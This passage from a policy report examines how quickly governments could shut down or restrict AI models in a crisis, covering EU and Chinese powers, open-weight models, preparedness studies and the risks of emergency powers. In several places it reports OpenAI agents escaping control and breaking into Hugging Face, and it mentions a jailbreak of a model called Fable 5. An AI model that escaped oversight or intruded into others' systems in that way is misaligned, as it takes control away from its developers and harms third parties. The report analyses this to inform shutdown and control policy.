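2. Evaluate a model and, if necessary, demand access to it (Article 92).
3. Require changes, up to taking the model off the market (Article 93).
4. Fine the developer (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

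These powers suit a slow problem better than an emergency. The Act sets no deadline for moving from a request for documents to a withdrawal, and it lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A determined regulator could still move faster. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in ten days, under a law not written for AI emergencies.

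The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Regulators also can't act on incidents they don't know about, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July incident from a company's blog post. The EU's voluntary code of practice should help a little, because it gives AI developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

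China's powers are broader but less specific to AI. Its Emergency Response Law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse. On a plain reading, that could include running an AI model. The law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

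The guidelines are advice to companies, however, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. Suspending access to a dangerous model is one of their own proposals. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, so he evidently did not think the existing system was enough. China could probably still shut down a hosted model at home within hours, because companies have to register most public generative AI services with regulators before launching them.

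### Chokepoints and open-weight models

The June suspension is the clearest example of an order that worked through a chokepoint, and the controls on Russia used American chipmaking technology as one. Without a chokepoint, even a binding rule works slowly. The EU took RT off television within a day of adopting its ban, because few companies distributed the channel, but three years later internet providers were blocking under a quarter of attempts to reach the banned sites. The owner of a chokepoint can also refuse to cooperate, as Apple and Google did when governments wanted centralised tracing apps.

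Hosted AI models meet this condition well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user, and Anthropic did so in under five hours. Research models are harder to shut down. OpenAI needed ten days to find and disable every version of its prototype.

Open-weight models hardly meet this condition, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A government could still order cloud companies to stop running a particular model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that computing providers suspend access to hardware if an AI system escapes control. These measures could work against a model that needs a large data centre, but not against one that runs on a few machines its user owns, or in a country that refuses to help.

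China faced a mild version of the problem in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through its technology companies and local governments. Regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The restrictions, like the earlier bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices, left everyone else free to use the software.

How quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model is a poor guide to how quickly it could remove a dangerous capability, because open models may have the same capability. In Anthropic's tests, the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Shutting down a hosted model when an open one can do the same thing mostly affects law-abiding users, but a shutdown at least gives defenders some time if the hosted model is well ahead.

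### Texts and systems prepared in advance

Preparation explains the speed of the export controls on Russia better than any other condition. It also helped the COVID certificate, whose engineers had a specification a month before politicians agreed on the law. But the EU banned RT in five days with little sign of preparation, because the ban was simple and cheap. Preparation can also spread mistakes, as when Australia reused Singapore's tracing software and had the same trouble with iPhones.

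Some texts exist for AI, but few have legal force, and a draft saves time only if someone with the authority to adopt it wants to. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had a draft before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was behind the July break-in, but it was still in committee almost five months later.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments could adopt after an AI crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerant gases and existed as a full draft years before governments were ready to agree to it. For AI, the paper proposes that governments settle the main obligations and definitions now, in modules that fit different kinds of crisis.

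This is sensible, but they would leave decisions on enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text. Similar questions have held up the pandemic agreement's annex for years, so a draft that doesn't answer them would speed up only the easy part of a negotiation.

### Visible harm and an agreed cause

Two similar crashes in under five months made the danger of the 737 MAX hard to deny, and it was clear who had invaded Ukraine. But the United States suspended Fable 5 without any public sign of harm, while the company disputed that there was a serious danger. An official who can sign an order alone can act even when others disagree about the cause.

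When many governments act, it seems to be enough for officials to agree roughly on what would stop the harm. They may not have to agree on who is to blame. In March 2020 most rich democracies imposed the same restrictions within two weeks, although the origin of the virus was unknown. WannaCry stopped spreading on its first day, seven months before six governments jointly blamed North Korea.

An AI emergency could fail even this easier test, because it might at first look like an ordinary hack or outage. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not whose. New reporting laws may shorten such delays. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires large developers to report within 24 hours an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January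 2027. These deadlines help only if a developer recognises the incident, and OpenAI's staff had misjudged an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Some failures will also do their damage before any official hears of them. In July 2024 the US security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many owners had to repair their machines by hand, and airlines and hospitals had problems for days. Governments need limits that work automatically against failures like that. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts producing dangerous output, and kill switches, which stop it altogether.

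Automatic trading halts were easier for stock exchanges to design than a similar trigger for AI emergencies would be. A share price is a single number that every exchange can see, and regulators could correct bad settings after halts that did little damage. Nobody has agreed on a comparable number for an AI system that is escaping control, and a real test of the settings might be a catastrophe.

### Shared interests and the rivalry between the United States and China

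Governments coordinated quickly when they wanted the same result. EU members wanted tourists back by the summer of 2021, and Ukraine's supporters gave up billions in trade to weaken Russia's army. Negotiators on the pandemic annex lack that kind of common aim and have not reached an agreement after years of talks.

A government can act alone to switch off a model run by a company in its jurisdiction, but it needs other governments to help stop developers everywhere from training or releasing a dangerous kind of model. Such a measure would achieve little without both the United States and China, and Wilkinson and colleagues see little chance at present that both would agree to one. They think the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods.

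The two countries share some fears. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, as seeing "more similarities than differences" in their safety concerns. Neither government would want to lose control of a system that could harm both countries. These fears are enough to support the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. A joint shutdown would require much more trust, because a country that stopped its models could fall behind if the other only pretended to stop.

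America's allies are a more likely coalition, but in the June suspension Washington cut off their access to American models without warning. That gives them a reason to reduce their dependence on those models before they help enforce American orders.

### How much a mistaken measure costs

Officials can act on thin evidence when a mistake is easy to undo. A five-minute trading halt or a day without a government website does limited damage. But this condition matters less when people are frightened enough. In early 2020, governments across the world closed schools despite the enormous disruption, many within days of one another.

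Withdrawing Fable 5 three days after its release probably caused about as little disruption as shutting down a leading model ever will. Shutdowns will become more disruptive as companies and public services build more of their work on particular models. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers could disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution worldwide. A government order to shut them all down would cause the same disruption.

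The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA consider partial measures, such as disabling one capability, which would cause less disruption than a full shutdown. Hospitals and banks could also keep a backup model ready. Without such preparation, officials will want stronger evidence before they act, and in a fast emergency they may not get it in time.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, whereas a company can restore a hosted model a week after taking it offline. This makes a short delay before an open release easier to justify than a shutdown afterwards, provided officials know about the release in advance.

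### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly argue that a crisis may be the only way to get binding international rules on AI. A shock makes the consequences of doing nothing worse and weakens the people who could normally block a decision, but only for a short time. Governments then mostly strengthen institutions that already exist, so what they can achieve depends on what they built beforehand.

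The best-developed example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks had the authority to respond. The crisis led to stricter capital rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that replaced a weaker forum. The WannaCry ransomware attack led to reforms in Britain but to few international rules, because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation, but the World Health Organization was weak and governments blamed one another.

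The Chernobyl nuclear accident, which the paper mentions only briefly, may be a better test because it took place during the Cold War. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, governments including the United States and the Soviet Union adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. This closely fits the argument, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and its experts had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But the first convention only required countries to share information, and the second only set out how they could ask for help. A binding convention on reactor safety came in 1994, eight years after the accident.

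A serious AI crisis could therefore produce an agreement on notification within months, even between rivals. Limits on what each country may build would probably take much longer.

The argument is also hard to disprove, even with more examples, because its supporters can always reply that a crisis that produced no new rules was too small or the institutions were too weak. The July break-in led to a bill and a voluntary accord but no binding federal law. That is only weak evidence against the argument, because the incident killed nobody and most people never noticed its effects. The study of 85 countries is stronger evidence against it, because it found no general link between natural disasters and better policy.

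Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in May 2020 that a gradual arrival of advanced AI should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there was a problem. The COVID-19 pandemic had offered all three opportunities, she argued, and most institutions had wasted them. She concluded that, unless institutions improved, nobody should expect a gradual arrival to go well by default.

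Sammy Martin drew a more hopeful lesson on the forum LessWrong the following month. He argued that governments and ordinary people react to an immediate danger more strongly than pessimists expect, but that the reaction fades once the danger seems less urgent.

In early 2020, most governments did little for weeks after the WHO raised the alarm, then imposed drastic measures almost simultaneously. A late but strong reaction can work against a virus, because preventing further infections still helps. It would work much less well against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or a failure that was over in an afternoon.

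### What governments could improvise

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to identify what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They avoided predicting which crisis was most likely, because such predictions have often failed. Britain, for example, ranked influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

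The August 2026 study began with 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. The researchers collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, to make the scenarios as different as possible.

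For each capability and scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions. Did the scenario call for the capability (A)? Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation (D)? Would the response fail without it (N)? They then scored its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. A government can use these ratings to rank capabilities by whatever rule it prefers. Under the "no-regret" rule, the score of a capability c is

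score(c) = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

so a capability ranks highly if it helps in many scenarios without severe side effects.

| Type of crisis | Gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62 percent |
| Concentration of power | 57 percent |
| Biological attack | 38 percent |
| Cyberattack | 36 percent |

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, which ranked cutting off a model's deployment first.

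The numbers are weak evidence. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and call the results illustrative. They also told raters to assume that any earlier capability in the chain was missing, which may have made each one look more necessary. But the order of the groups is plausible. CISA could order agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software within hours because it had an office and a legal power for that purpose. Nobody in the US government had an equivalent role when OpenAI's agents escaped.

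Exercises are the usual way to find such gaps before a crisis. CISA held one on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and another that September. The exercises led to a January 2025 playbook, which describes how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily but gives no one new authority to order a shutdown.

An exercise achieves little if the government doesn't act on the findings. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans and capabilities were not sufficient, but it had still not acted on many of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, but it still classes AI in its risk register as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

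*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), a paper from that March by the lead researcher, examines why such preparation is scarce. It argues that developers concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what they would do together if prevention failed. A company that prepares bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, players who did not know where the dangerous threshold lay contributed too little to avoid it, even when they preferred to cooperate.

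Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in these plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and they could lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised.

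A registry might have helped in both of the summer's incidents. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have discovered before 12 June that they disagreed about how to respond to a narrow jailbreak, and OpenAI's staff might have had a written instruction to stop the test. But as Mengesha acknowledges, companies have good reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise promise limits what they can do later. An early alarm also doesn't guarantee a fast response. The International Health Regulations, one of the paper's models, produced an early alarm in 2020, but most governments waited for weeks.

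### The case against ready-made emergency powers

Powers that let governments act faster also make it easier for them to act without good reason. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fears of catastrophic AI risks "threaten to normalize" the use of emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Frazier does take the possibility of an AI emergency seriously, and *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines how US state governments could keep functioning after one. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) adds that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression.

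The June suspension gives this objection real support, since officials gave no reasons in their letter and set no end date.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers, is the standard example of an emergency law that lasted. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it renewed several more times.

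One of those two was section 215, which let investigators obtain business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked secret documents. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this collection, and Congress ended the practice that year. The expanded version of section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the Act became law.

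Defenders of emergency powers reply that good design can limit the danger. Wilkinson and colleagues want powers that take effect only under defined conditions, with court oversight and strict transparency. A similar argument has taken place about emergency powers in general. Law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defended using such powers for worthwhile ends, and Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, accused them of excusing illegal acts with good aims. Chachko and Linos replied on Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, that they were proposing a test for courts in stable democracies, where judges review emergency measures and clear sunset clauses limit them.

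Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The EU's COVID certificate expired on schedule after one extension, when hardly anyone still wanted it. Israel's phone-tracking law stayed in force past its expiry date because parliament had dissolved, and the EU has kept renewing its ban on RT. A sunset clause seems to work when renewal requires a real decision and no powerful group still benefits from the measure. Even the PATRIOT Act's clauses had some value, since the 2015 deadline gave critics in Congress a chance to demand changes.

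The Cato Institute has proposed stricter limits, under which a US president's emergency declaration would expire after about 20 days unless Congress approved it. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, so Congress could impose such a limit. But it would not have affected the June suspension, because the Commerce Department used a permanent export law that required no emergency declaration, and the order ended before the 20th day anyway. Limits on AI shutdowns would have to apply to the order itself, whichever law it relied on.

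Defined triggers protect people best when an outsider can check whether they have occurred. Anyone can see that a share price has fallen by 10 percent, but a government and a company could argue for weeks over whether an AI system is out of control. The AI Kill Switch Act relies partly on triggers open to this kind of dispute, and it sets no maximum length for a shutdown. Adding a time limit would answer part of Frazier's objection without slowing the government's first response, because the limit matters only after the order has taken effect.
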